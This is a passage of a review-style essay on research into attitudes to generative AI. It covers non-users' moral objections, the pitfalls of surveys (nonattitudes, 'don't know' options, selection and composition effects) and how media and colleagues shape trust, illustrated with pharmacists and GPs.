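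*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) found a similar mixture of reasons among scientists who write code. The ethical reasons for not adopting AI tools included 25 mentions of the environment and 24 of general ethical problems, such as how companies train their models. Another 13 expressed general mistrust, though the example given, that machine learning "has serious limitations", is a doubt about performance. One scientist would use AI only if "desperate" because of its environmental impact, which would remain even if the tool wrote perfect code.

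Better performance can strengthen an artist's objection to AI. An artist who objects to a company training its model on her drawings is unlikely to be reassured if the model imitates them well. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) describes queer artists who refuse to use generative AI or have removed their art from searchable platforms. The researchers interpret these choices as a way to regain control and resist collectively.

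Others object to how institutions impose technology. Michael, a participant interviewed for Fernandes and McIntyre's *Giving Voice to Generative AI Refusal in Rhetoric and Writing Studies*, compares AI to Turnitin, a program that checks students' work for plagiarism. He points out that most campuses still offer Turnitin even though scholars have written many criticisms of it. He expects institutional pressures and administrative incentives to matter for AI too.

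In *Why office workers are turning against AI*, the journalist Brian Merchant (2026) argues that attitudes to AI at work depend mainly on power. In his view, people like it if they can decide when to use it and feel safe from replacement, surveillance and worse working conditions. His evidence is employer reviews on the jobs site Glassdoor. Directors and more senior leaders were the most positive about AI, while insurance claims adjusters were 98% negative. Among reviews mentioning AI, the positive share fell from 81% in 2019 to 43% in 2026.

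Merchant adds that managers rarely face discipline for an error in an AI-written memo, whereas accountants and customer service staff are held accountable for their work. If two people agree on how often a tool fails, the one with more to lose could therefore still reasonably distrust it more. But the reviewers include workers who already use AI, so the figures do not isolate attitudes before use. Jobs differ in their tasks as well as in power, and 9% of the criticisms were that the employer was moving too slowly on AI, so not every critic wants less of it.

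Research on deliberate non-use shows that such objections can survive experience. In *Resistance to Generative AI*, Wells, Steffen and colleagues (2025) first asked experienced users to describe situations in which they had chosen not to use AI, then asked people in a second survey how likely they would be to use or avoid it in those situations. Concerns about output quality, ethics and the loss of human connection all predicted non-use. A news release from BYU, where most of the researchers work, mentions eulogies and heartfelt messages among the situations. Mourners may want a grieving friend's own words even if a chatbot could write a more polished eulogy.

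The news release calls these people "non-users", but those in the first survey had already adopted AI and were declining to use it for particular purposes. Their reasons may differ from those of a pharmacist who has never tried it. *Opting out of generative AI* (Ulloa, Kulshrestha and Kacperski, 2026) also counts both refusing AI and giving it up as avoidance, so findings about deliberate non-use may not apply to people who never started.

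### Checking moral objections

Evidence can still count against an objection that is described as moral. Most of the objections above rest partly on factual claims, some of which may be false.

| Objection | A factual claim it may rest on | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on jobs | The tool will cost colleagues their work | Staffing and pay before and after employers introduced it |
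| Consent | The company trained its model on work without permission | Licences, court findings and company disclosures |
| Environmental cost | The tool uses a great deal of power and water | Measurements of power and water per task |
| Employers' power | Managers will use the tool to monitor staff | Contracts, software settings and managers' conduct elsewhere |

The pharmacist could examine all of this evidence without using a chatbot.

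Facts about AI's power demands seem to influence some people. A Georgia Tech article on "AI veganism", the practice of abstaining from AI on principle, describes a preliminary study in which greater awareness of these demands affected how people used AI. If higher estimates can discourage use, lower ones might reassure some abstainers.

Other people would object whatever the consequences. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, measured such opposition by asking people, for instance, whether they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The study distinguishes this from opposition that depends on expected results, such as harm to civilians. A hospital could similarly ask its pharmacists whether they would still refuse a chatbot that made fewer errors than they do, used little power and came from a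 company that had paid for all its training text. Those who said yes would have an objection that does not depend on these facts.

Learning a moral view from others is also more controversial than learning a fact from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a dispute between pessimists, who see a problem in relying on other people's word about morality, and optimists, who do not. The pharmacist can take a colleague's word that a chatbot invented a dose, but if the pessimists are right, she would need to consider his reasons for herself before accepting his view that using chatbots is wrong.

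A moral objection may also be a respectable excuse for a dislike. A lawyer who hates learning new software might give AI's water use as her reason for avoiding it. Colleagues might suspect this if she found a new objection each time someone answered the last one, or if she showed no concern about water elsewhere in her life. But she might have several sincere objections, and lawyers who enjoy using chatbots have their own motive to play down the harms. Even if her concern began as an excuse, her figures for water use could be right, and her colleagues would have to check them to find out.

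## What non-users' survey answers measure

A pharmacist who has never used a chatbot might tick "not much trust" because she firmly objects to AI, or because the form required an answer and that one seemed safe. Her employer couldn't tell which from her answer. Comparing her with colleagues who use chatbots is also difficult, because people choose whether to use them.

### Opinions made up on the spot

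In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many people have no real opinion on issues that divide politicians, and that they answer survey questions about them more or less at random. Researchers call such answers nonattitudes. He based this on interviews with the same Americans, repeated about every two years. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had all answered by tossing a coin.

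Converse explained this with a model in which some people hold a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random. If *c* is the share with a fixed opinion, the share who give the same answer twice is:

*c* + (1 − *c*) ÷ 2

For this to equal 13 in 20, *c* must be 30%. Another 35% would give the same answer twice by luck, so more than half of the people who seemed consistent would have been guessing. The model almost perfectly fitted one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electricity. It fitted the others less well, probably because some people had really changed their minds.

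Badly written questions could also produce unstable answers. Converse checked this and found that people who had raised an issue themselves elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers to the same questions. Ambivalence is another possible cause, and it is harder to rule out. A doctor who wants less typing but fears mistakes might favour AI after a long clinic and oppose it after reading about an error.

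To test whether people invent opinions, George Bishop and his colleagues asked whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975. No such law existed, but a third of respondents gave a firm opinion, according to *Vanity Fair* (2019), a University of Cincinnati news item. In *Opinions on Fictitious Issues* (1986), Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick then gave different groups different versions of questions about three invented issues. They concluded that people answer largely because they feel pressure from the form of the question and from how the interviewer handles a "don't know".

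In later polls, fewer people gave opinions on imaginary laws. When YouGov asked about the imaginary Act in Britain, 9% wanted to repeal it and 9% wanted to keep it, as Jones reports in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* In an American poll by HuffPost and YouGov about an imaginary law on Ukraine, nearly a quarter gave an opinion, while 76% said they did not know enough.

These answers are not entirely random. *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) found that British people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on an invented issue, while those who knew more about politics were less likely to. Sturgis and Smith argue that people work out what the question probably means and answer that instead, guided by party loyalty and current debates. Brookings' *The Obamacare repeal and the illusion of public opinion* describes how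 adding President Clinton's name to the question about the fake Act moved answers along party lines. Similarly, a nurse who has never heard of a particular AI product might answer a question about it from her opinion of technology companies. Her answer would reveal little about the product but could still express a firm belief.

AI does exist, and most non-users have heard of it, so the share who invent opinions about it may be smaller than a third. But some surveys ask people about AI when they know almost nothing about it. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans between 8 and 14 May 2025, and began by showing them a definition of generative AI. Of these, 145 were not at all familiar with it and another 18 had first heard of it during the survey. The researchers still asked all of them how often it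 makes mistakes.

### What a "don't know" option does to the results

Surveys of general practitioners (GPs), the UK's family doctors, show how much the results depend on respondents who give no opinion. Kharko, Locher and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, questioned 1,006 GPs between 2 and 22 February 2024 through Doctors.net.uk, a website for doctors. They asked about ChatGPT, Bard and Bing AI by name. Of the GPs, 801 had never used such tools in clinical practice. One question asked how the tools would affect "my risk of having legal action taken against me". The last two columns below exclude "don't know" answers.

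| Effect on legal risk | All users (205) | All non-users (801) | Users with an opinion (149) | Non-users with an opinion (414) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 6% | 1% | 9% | 2% |
| Neither | 35% | 16% | 48% | 31% |
| Increase | 31% | 34% | 43% | 67% |
| Don't know | 27% | 48% | – | – |

Among all GPs, non-users were only 3 percentage points more likely than users to expect a greater legal risk, but the gap was 24 points among GPs who had an opinion. Reporting only the second figure would hide that nearly half of the non-users had no view. If the survey had forced them to choose, the share of non-users expecting greater risk could have been anywhere from 34% to 83%.

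Leaving out the undecided can even reverse a comparison. In the same survey, 57% of users and 51% of non-users agreed that AI could increase harm to patients, which makes users look more worried. But 27% of users disagreed, compared with 13% of non-users. Among only the GPs who agreed or disagreed, 68% of users and 80% of non-users agreed, which makes non-users look more worried.

Whether a survey offers a neutral option also affects what its answers measure. The next survey, reported in *General practitioners' opinions of generative artificial intelligence in the UK* (Kharko, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), questioned 1,005 GPs between 7 and 26 January 2025. It offered six levels of agreement and "don't know", but no midpoint. A GP who expected AI to make no difference to errors had to lean towards agreeing or disagreeing, or answer "don't know". About a third chose "don't know" on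 each of errors, patient harm and unequal care. The overall percentages include these answers, but the comparisons between groups leave them out. This is why 79% of all GPs are reported as agreeing that they would need more training or support, while the figures for men and women are 89% and 93%.

Adding a midpoint would not entirely solve this, because some people would tick it to mean "no difference" and others to mean "no idea". Researchers need to offer both answers and report how many people chose each.

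### What GPs meant by "AI" and by "use"

The 2025 survey also invited GPs to "add any comments about the topic or the survey". Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care*, analysed comments from 611 GPs, 438 of whom had not used generative AI in clinical practice. Several wrote that they had too little experience to comment, but others had strong views. One wrote, "Not used it and frightened of it being implemented", and another hoped to retire before "all this nonsense" took over. In the 2024 survey, a GP described herself as "fearful, but ignorant!"

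Her fear may well be sincere, but it should not count as a judgment about how well a chatbot drafts a referral letter. The comments also can't show how common such fear is, because commenting was optional and users were more likely than non-users to comment.

The GPs were also writing about different things. Some non-users wrote about a tool, saying for example that it was good for letters. One wrote about the industry, objecting to billionaires controlling doctors' work, and another about society, suggesting that AI could end medicine as doctors know it. The researchers had supplied a definition and examples such as ChatGPT, but they accept that respondents may still have understood the term differently. A year later, Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues asked 1,004 GPs how they saw AI's current relationship with their profession (*Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future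 of the primary care profession*, 2026). Of these, 46% saw it as a collaborator, 21% as a simple tool like a stethoscope, and 10% as a potential competitor, while 23% were unsure.

Survey answers can depend on what a thing is called. Brookings reports that in September 2013, 37% of Americans disapproved of the Affordable Care Act, but 46% disapproved of "Obamacare", which is the same law. A GP might accept "software that drafts notes from a recording" but reject "AI in the consulting room".

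"Non-user" can be just as unclear. The 2025 survey asked GPs whether they had ever "purposely" used generative AI to assist in clinical practice (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025, *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*). A GP whose records software summarised letters with AI could truthfully answer no, and might not even know that the software used AI. One woman recorded as a non-user commented that the technology had helped her communicate with patients, because English was not her first language. Another recorded non-user complained that the responses sounded fake. These two respondents may have misread the question, used a chatbot outside their clinical work, or seen what a colleague's chatbot had written.

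Surveys that ask only about current use also count people who have given up a tool as non-users. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, surveyed 598 GPs about software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes. They found 240 current users, 136 past users and 222 people who had never used it. Asking only "Do you use an AI scribe?" would have put 358 GPs down as non-users, although 38% of them had first-hand experience. Only 30 of the 222 who had never used a scribe said they did not intend to, so non-use did not usually mean refusal.

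### Differences that existed before anyone used AI

Suppose a survey finds that 60% of a chatbot's users trust it, compared with 30% of non-users. This 30-point gap may overstate the effect of using the chatbot. If 50% of the users already trusted it before they began, 20 points of the gap are a selection effect and use accounts for only 10.

Use accounts for all 10 points only if users' trust would have stayed at 50% had they never started. Suppose non-users' trust rose from 25% to 30% over the same months, perhaps because newspapers reported on better models. If users would have gained the same 5 points anyway, use accounts for only 5 of the 30 points.

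A survey at a single date cannot separate these effects. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (Rafe and Das, 2026) analysed a Pew survey of American adults from August 2024. People who used generative AI had about 1.7 times the odds of giving a more favourable answer about its impact, after adjustment for age, education, income, political ideology and other characteristics. Rafe and Das warn against reading this causally, since the result could also arise if people who already favoured AI were more likely to use it. Adjusting for age or income does not rule this out, because two people of the same age and income can still have had different opinions of AI beforehand.

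Pew's question was about AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years, so even a causal result would not have shown that using a tool builds trust in it.

### How distrust can rise when nobody changes their mind

Repeating a survey every year creates a different problem, because the group of non-users changes as people start using AI. Suppose 20 of 50 non-users distrust AI, and 20 of the other 30 start using it over the next year. The share of non-users who distrust AI then rises from 40% to 67%, even if nobody has changed their mind.

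| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 50 | 30 |
| Non-users who distrust AI | 20 | 20 |
| Share who distrust AI | 40% | 67% |

Average distrust among non-users can rise sharply even if nobody changes their mind, because the membership of the group can change. This is called a composition effect.

Average trust can even fall among users and non-users at the same time. Suppose 50 existing users rate their trust at 70 out of 100, the 20 people who switch rate theirs at 50, and the 30 remaining non-users rate theirs at 20. When the 20 switch, average trust among users falls from 70 to about 64, because the newcomers trust AI less than existing users do. Average trust among non-users falls from 32 to 20, because their most trusting members have left. The average across all 100 people stays at 51.

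Such an effect could be large in the GP surveys. The share of GPs who had not used generative AI in clinical practice fell from 80% in February 2024 to 75% in January 2025 and 48% in January 2026. In 2024, 276 of the 801 non-users expected the tools to increase their legal risk. If none of those 276 had started using AI by 2026, and no GP had changed their mind about the risk, the share of non-users expecting greater risk would have risen from 34% to about 57%. Nobody can check how much of this happened, because the surveys were anonymous and the researchers could not link a GP's answers across years. The 2026 survey also replaced the earlier opinion questions.

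### Questions and a study design that would separate the reasons

A low trust score can come from ignorance, indifference, distrust or a moral objection, and a single question about trust cannot show which. In the American survey by Kelley and colleagues, non-users trusted AI's results the least, but they were about as likely as users to believe that it often makes mistakes, so their lower trust can't simply be an expectation of more errors. A hospital could learn more by asking its pharmacists several questions about one tool and one task, such as a chatbot that checks doses.

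| Possible reason | Question | Answer that would suggest it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Do you know enough about this tool to have an opinion of it? | No |
| Indifference | Would it help with any part of your job? | No, and she expects no particular harm from it |
| Distrust | What do you think would happen if you relied on it? | She expects wrong doses or leaked records |
| Moral objection | If it worked well, would it still be wrong for a colleague to use it? | Yes, and she can explain why |

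A pharmacist could give more than one of these answers, so the hospital should not force her into a single category. It should also ask separately whether she has used the tool before, uses it now, or has software with AI built in.

The hospital could ask the questions twice, a few weeks apart, before anyone has access to the tool. If someone's answers changed and no news or experience explained it, their opinions were probably weak or mixed. The hospital could also describe the tool as "AI" to a random half of the staff and as "dose-checking software" to the rest, to measure how much the label affects their answers.

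It could then give access to a random half of the pharmacists and question everyone again after six months. Suppose 60 of the 100 pharmacists with access try the tool, and 34% of those 100 distrust it, compared with 40% of the 100 without access. The offer reduced distrust by 6 percentage points. If the offer changed nothing for the 40 who never opened the tool, the reduction among the 60 who did was 10 points, since 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10.

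Comparing the 60 pharmacists who tried the tool with the 40 who didn't would bring back the selection effect, because the more trusting ones probably tried it first. Keeping everyone in their original group avoids both this and the composition effect. The earlier answers of the 40 could still help the hospital understand why they stayed away. A demonstration might help someone who had said she knew too little about the tool, but it probably wouldn't help someone who thought using it was wrong.

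## How media coverage shapes attitudes toward AI

Reading about AI can change what people say about it within minutes. In recent experiments, information about risks moderately lowered trust, while changing the slant or wording made little difference. But researchers measured these effects in a single sitting, on members of the public rather than on a profession, so it is much less certain how years of news affect a pharmacist who has never used a chatbot.

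### How a story can influence someone without experience

People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can recall an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. The news covers self-driving car crashes but not uneventful journeys, so readers can easily picture a crash. *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle, 2026) cites research showing that such stories make the cars seem less safe despite their actual safety records. A pharmacist who remembers a story about a chatbot inventing medical references could similarly be right that chatbots do this but wrong about how often.

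Coverage also frames a subject by stressing some aspects of it over others. A newspaper could present a hospital chatbot as a helper that gives pharmacists more time with patients or as a threat that lets the hospital employ fewer pharmacists, and both stories could be accurate. In a stricter kind of framing, only the wording differs. For example, a doctor could say that a treatment saves 40 of 50 patients or that 10 of the 50 will die.

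Finally, readers can learn from a story who favours a technology. If a pharmacist keeps reading that hospital managers want chatbots and her union opposes them, she may take a side before she knows what a chatbot does. *When AI is (not) in your camp* describes five studies of political loyalty and trust, with 3,293 participants in the United States and Germany. Conservatives and liberals each placed more trust in chatbots they saw as sharing their politics. When the researchers made a chatbot seem closer to people's own views, people trusted it more and had a stronger intention to use it.

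### How different channels portray AI

In *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how five channels described health uses of language models, the software behind chatbots. They collected English-language material from December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to December 2024, and used a language model to help sort it. An item could be classed as focusing on a single case, discussing the wider context, both or neither.

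| Channel | Items | Single case | Wider context | Explains how the models generate text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 2,254 | 75% | 32% | Under 3% |
| Research press releases | 634 | 64% | 13% | Under 3% |
| YouTube | 3,559 | 43% | 12% | 31% |
| TikTok | 3,272 | 62% | 7% | 0.2% |
| Reddit | 12,054 | 50% | 6% | 1.1% |

A single case is easy to remember and could make a chatbot look skilled or dangerous, but it doesn't show how often the chatbot succeeds or fails. One person feared losing their job after ChatGPT produced a knee exercise plan "in seconds", while another described advice on knee pain that could have made the injury worse.

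The tone was mostly positive and became more so over the two years. TikTok and YouTube content was the most favourable, and news was roughly neutral on average. About 79% of news items and 76% of YouTube videos mentioned risks to the quality of information, such as false answers and invented citations. TikTok and Reddit posts mentioned risks less often, and only 3% of TikTok posts and 6% of Reddit posts raised possible harm to human care, such as weaker relationships between patients and doctors. Someone who learns about chatbots from a newspaper is therefore more likely to hear about their errors than someone who learns about them from TikTok.

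These figures count what people published, so a video with a million viewers counts the same as a post that nobody read. The software's risk labels also agreed only moderately with human judgments.

Newspaper coverage of AI may have become more negative when ChatGPT was released. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an analysis of headlines from before and after the release, which found that coverage increased and sentiment became more negative, especially in regional media. Zhou and colleagues found growing optimism, which is compatible with this result because their material began only after the release and came mostly from social media.

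### Media habits and values

*In AI We Trust* (2025) used a nationally representative survey of US adults to compare people's media habits with their attitudes toward AI. It measured trust in the people and organisations responsible for managing AI, rather than trust in a chatbot's answers. People with more of this trust supported AI more strongly, partly because they saw greater benefits and smaller risks. The link between media habits and trust differed significantly between liberals and conservatives, as did the link between trust and support. The researchers see this as a sign that Americans are beginning to interpret information about AI politically.

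The attitude may have come first, as with the gap between users and non-users. A conservative who already distrusts technology companies may choose programmes that criticise them. Much of the research leaves it unclear which came first. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on surveys, while only 12.4% used survey experiments.

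An experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a tiny scale, shows how values can shape what people learn from a text. In *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*, Dan Kahan and colleagues (2009) studied the views of Americans, most of whom knew little or nothing about the subject. Some participants read a short, balanced account of its possible benefits and risks, while others received almost no information.

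People who had not read the account held similar views, whatever their values. Among those who had read it, people who valued individual freedom and established authority leaned toward the benefits, while people who valued equality and collective responsibility leaned toward the risks. The account contained support for both conclusions, and readers seem to have given more weight to the part that fit their values.

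A hospital might see the same result if it sent a balanced leaflet on chatbots to pharmacists who knew nothing about them. Pharmacists who welcome competition and new business might focus on the time chatbots save, while those who worry about companies' power might focus on the use of patient data. The pharmacists would then know more about chatbots but disagree more about them. However, people now know far more about AI than Americans knew about nanotechnology in 2009, so media coverage may already have caused much of any such division.

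### Experiments on risk and framing

Jiawei Zhou, who led the comparison of channels, also ran an experiment on warnings. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), 384 US adults read a series of cards, each explaining a risk of language models and giving an example of a poor answer to a health question. Another 116 people saw only the usual line that AI can make mistakes. Everyone then looked at the same five chatbot conversations about health and rated their trust on a scale adapted from McKnight and colleagues' research on the legal advice website.

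Average trust was 2.73 out of 5 among people who read the cards and 3.13 among those who did not, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and researchers often call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium. Cards about risks specific to health lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than cards about general risks. Explaining why the models make such errors may have lowered trust slightly further, but that difference could be due to chance.

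The cards reduced people's preference for chatbots over ordinary web search for medical questions and for help with living with an impairment, but had little effect on their preference for chatbots as emotional companions. They did not make people more confident about when to use a chatbot, so a warning may make people more wary without helping them decide which answers to check.

Most participants already used language models fairly often, so the result does not directly measure the effect on non-users. People who knew less about AI lost more trust, so non-users might react more strongly. But participants had to rate the importance of each risk and write down their thoughts. Few people read a newspaper that carefully, so ordinary coverage may have a weaker effect.

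Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used material closer to ordinary journalism. They asked 97 Americans for their views before and after reading excerpts from three published articles about severe dangers from AI. Afterwards, the readers saw AI's effect on society less favourably and had less faith in safety testing. The evidence for the first change was very strong. The evidence for the second was weaker, and part of that change may have come from asking different questions before and after. The articles made little or no difference to views on whether AI would replace human workers.

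The main part of the experiment tested whether describing AI as though it were human affects readers. The other 718 participants read about language models or recommendation systems in one of two versions. Some read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The evidence favoured no difference between the versions on 12 of 13 measures. A small effect could still build up over years of reading, but in one session the content of an article seems to matter more than this aspect of its wording.

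Brauner and colleagues studied 1,151 people, chosen to match the German working population by age and gender. Each person read a favourable or unfavourable mock newspaper article, a few sentences long, about robots that work alongside people in factories. Each article concerned workers' autonomy, safety or job security. Readers noticed the slant and rated the unfavourable articles as much more frightening.

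Their opinions of the robots differed far less. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the robots' overall value at an average of 60.0 after a positive article and 56.8 after a negative one, and the benefits at 64.8 and 62.8. These gaps were about 0.16 and 0.11 standard deviations. The gap for risk was larger, at about 0.3. The paper reports that negative articles raised perceived risk, but its average risk scores are lower after negative articles, probably because higher scores meant greater safety.

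Even these gaps may overstate the effect of framing, because one pair of articles differed in facts as well as slant, with serious injuries falling by 30% in one and rising by 30% in the other. The experiment also had no group that read nothing, so it is impossible to tell whether the positive articles raised opinions or the negative ones lowered them.

### News about AI compared with other science news

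People may also react differently to a discovery because it involves AI. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, tested this in a preregistered study of 1,491 members of a representative US panel in March and April 2024. Half of the participants read three short texts about AI, and the other half read about other scientific advances in the same fields. After each text, participants rated how much they agreed that they trusted the advance "based on the information provided".

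| Field | Text about AI | Text about other science | How much lower trust was for AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can do | How babies learn language through rhythm | 0.75 |
| Medicine | Software that detects cervical cancer in images | An experimental mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer | 0.23 |
| Relationships | Romance with chatbots | The brain chemistry of love | 1.22 |

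The large gaps for language and relationships are hard to interpret because the paired texts describe such different things. People who use GPT-4 may have to rely on its answers, but nobody has to rely on the fact that babies learn through rhythm. Someone can also accept the chemistry of love and still dislike the idea of dating a chatbot. The two medical texts, which both describe tools for fighting cancer, are the most alike and produced the smallest gap. A later analysis found that gap almost entirely among women (about 0.35, compared with 0.03 among men).

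The reasons for the gaps also seemed to vary. Of the explanations the researchers measured, greater fear mattered most for language and weaker excitement for medicine. But people rated their feelings and trust at the same time, so distrust could have made them fearful rather than the other way round.

These participants were probably closer to non-users than those in Zhou's experiment. Three quarters of the people who read about AI rated their awareness of it in the lowest two of five categories, and earlier awareness did not change the results. Again, the experiment had no group that read nothing, so it cannot show whether news about AI raises or lowers trust. It shows only that people trusted these AI advances less than the alternatives immediately after reading a paragraph on each.

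### Being told about bias and seeing it

Guo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Bias on Adoption Through Trust*, compared the effects of reading about gender bias in generative AI and encountering it firsthand. In August 2024, 437 US adults read an essay about either this bias or the development of generative AI in general. They then used a mock image generator to draw people in two occupations, such as surgeon and engineer. The generator showed half of the participants only men and the rest equal numbers of men and women.

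Neither the essay on bias nor the all-male pictures had a clear effect on trust overall. On a five-point scale, people who saw only men scored 0.08 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who had read about bias scored 0.10 points higher. This could also be due to chance, but it makes it unlikely that the essay greatly reduced trust. Some people may not have noticed the pattern in eight pictures, or may not have thought it made the tool less reliable.

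The researchers found an effect that depended on people's social circles. Among people who felt strongly that those around them approved of AI, the all-male pictures lowered trust by 0.45 points in those who had read the general essay, but caused no significant fall in those who had read about bias. Perhaps the bias surprised only people who had heard nothing but good about AI. If so, a warning before first use could soften the disappointment.

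This explanation needs another test before anyone relies on it. The researchers had predicted that reading about bias would make seeing it more damaging, but the experiment did not support this. They had also asked how the essay, the pictures and social approval would combine, but had not predicted the answer. They measured social approval instead of assigning it at random, so people with supportive friends may have differed in other ways. The effect on people's intention to use AI was small and uncertain, and the researchers did not check whether people later used it.

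### The fall in acceptance in Switzerland

Real news coverage lasts much longer than an experiment. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed 1,514 people in Switzerland in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and another 1,488 in July and August 2023. Both surveys asked how acceptable it would be for AI to make seven kinds of decision, including setting an insurance premium, diagnosing a patient and releasing a prisoner.

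The share of answers that called this "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9% to 30.1%, and the share saying that only humans should decide rose from 18.0% to 25.5%. These are averages across the seven decisions, so they do not mean that 30% of people rejected every use of AI. The share of all negative answers, including milder objections, rose less, from 47% to 52%.

Swiss media covered AI far more during the boom, and Baumann and colleagues think that reports of false answers and bias probably contributed to the change. Their survey cannot isolate that effect, because almost everyone lived through the same boom. By the summer of 2023, only 3.6% of respondents had never heard of ChatGPT. About 45% had tried it, so some may have become more sceptical after seeing its mistakes. Politicians were also discussing AI more often.

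Respondents may also have understood the question differently in 2023. Both surveys gave the same definition of AI, with examples such as digital assistants and self-driving cars. But someone who thought of shopping recommendations in 2022 might have thought of ChatGPT in 2023, and been more alarmed by the idea of it deciding who leaves prison.

The two surveys also questioned different people. The researchers weighted both samples to match the population on characteristics such as age, education and political orientation, which makes the averages more comparable. But they couldn't tell whether people who read more about AI became more opposed to it than people who read less.

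Switzerland's language regions might allow a better test of media influence, since their residents tend to follow different media. Acceptance of AI in the medical decisions fell significantly among French speakers. Baumann and colleagues suggest that differences in coverage may partly explain such regional patterns, but they did not compare the regions' newspaper coverage. If French-language papers had been harsher about medical AI just before acceptance fell, the case for a media effect would be stronger, though other differences between the regions could still be responsible.

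### How far the findings apply to professionals

None of these message experiments set out to study a profession. Two surveys measured doctors' attitudes toward AI, but neither shows what the doctors had read or whether it changed their minds. *Attitude and perception toward artificial intelligence among German physicians* found a rather positive attitude among 445 doctors with intensive care experience in 2024. However, only 620 of the 7,475 doctors contacted replied, and they may have been the ones most interested in AI. *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* found that doctors who had more to do with AI were more enthusiastic and less sceptical about it.

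General news might affect professionals less than it affects the public, because professionals can judge it against their knowledge of the work. A pharmacist who reads that a chatbot got a dose wrong can tell whether the mistake was dangerous and whether the usual checks would have caught it. She could also become more worried than other readers if she sees that the checks would have missed it.

The trade press could have a stronger effect than general news. In Zhou's experiment, warnings about health lowered trust in AI for health information more than general warnings did. By the same logic, an article in a pharmacy journal about a missed drug interaction might affect a pharmacist more than a newspaper article about AI and society, although she may have already read about the case elsewhere.

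Researchers could test this by assigning pharmacists who have never used a chatbot to read a newspaper's account of an error, a trade journal's account of the same error, or nothing. They would need to measure trust immediately afterward and again a month later, because existing experiments cannot show whether an effect outlasts the session.

Guidance from a professional body is harder to compare with news because it can change what people are allowed to do as well as what they believe. If a regulator told pharmacists that they could use chatbots for leaflets but not for doses, a pharmacist who trusted the tool might stop checking doses with it. A less trusting colleague might start using it for leaflets because she now knew it was allowed, even though her opinion of it hadn't improved.

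## How colleagues and professional communities shape attitudes toward AI

When a colleague tells the pharmacist that a chatbot saves him an hour a day, she gets some evidence about how well it works. She also learns that someone in her hospital can use a chatbot and say so without embarrassment. Social psychologists call these two effects informational and normative influence, and they can conflict. A convincing demonstration might settle her doubts about the chatbot's accuracy, but it wouldn't help if the senior pharmacists looked down on people who use one.

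### How developers judge a tool from other people's examples

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *It would work for me too*, interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. All had used AI tools that write code, such as GitHub Copilot, and had read or written about them on sites such as Reddit and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. Their accounts suggest that a developer typically goes through these steps:

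1. She comes across the tool in a post or video and has little idea what to expect.
2. She compares the example with her own work. One developer watched someone using Copilot on YouTube and thought, "that's how it would work for me too."
3. She looks for more examples, including failures, to find out which tasks and programming languages the tool handles well.
4. She decides whether it is worth trying.
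5. She repeats someone else's example in her own project and adjusts her opinion.

Developers found an account of using an AI tool credible if it showed the exact request and what the tool produced, preferably on video. They wanted to see the tool used on a real project with many files rather than a set exercise, and on a range of tasks, not just in one impressive screenshot. They also wanted the author's settings so they could repeat the example. One developer described unverifiable reports as "misinformation".

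Developers also considered how many people agreed and how much expertise they had. One gave little weight to a post about Tabnine, a code tool, because hardly anyone had responded to it. Another pointed out that a thousand people might vote for a piece of code while two security specialists warned that it was dangerous. Like Goldman's novice, he thought counting supporters was not enough.

Exaggerated praise could lead developers to abandon a tool. A developer who had read that Tabnine wrote 20% to 30% of the code in a file stopped using it after finding that it mostly just finished lines. Bad reviews could keep developers from trying a tool at all. One developer ignored complaints about features he didn't need, but usually didn't try a tool if the complaints concerned the feature he wanted. He would then not find out if those complaints were wrong, which is the avoidance trap described earlier.

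In a second study, Cheng's team showed 11 other developers a mock-up of Copilot that displayed how many people had accepted or rejected each suggestion. One found it reassuring that hundreds of others had seen the same code. Another objected that their acceptance had nothing to do with whether the code would work in his project. A third developer said he often rejected suggestions because he was only experimenting, so a high rejection rate would not always mean the code was bad.

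All the developers interviewed had gone on to use the tools, so the study leaves out anyone who read the same posts and did not use them. Developers can also test code by running it, while a pharmacist has no equally quick way to check a colleague's claim that a chatbot gives safe advice.

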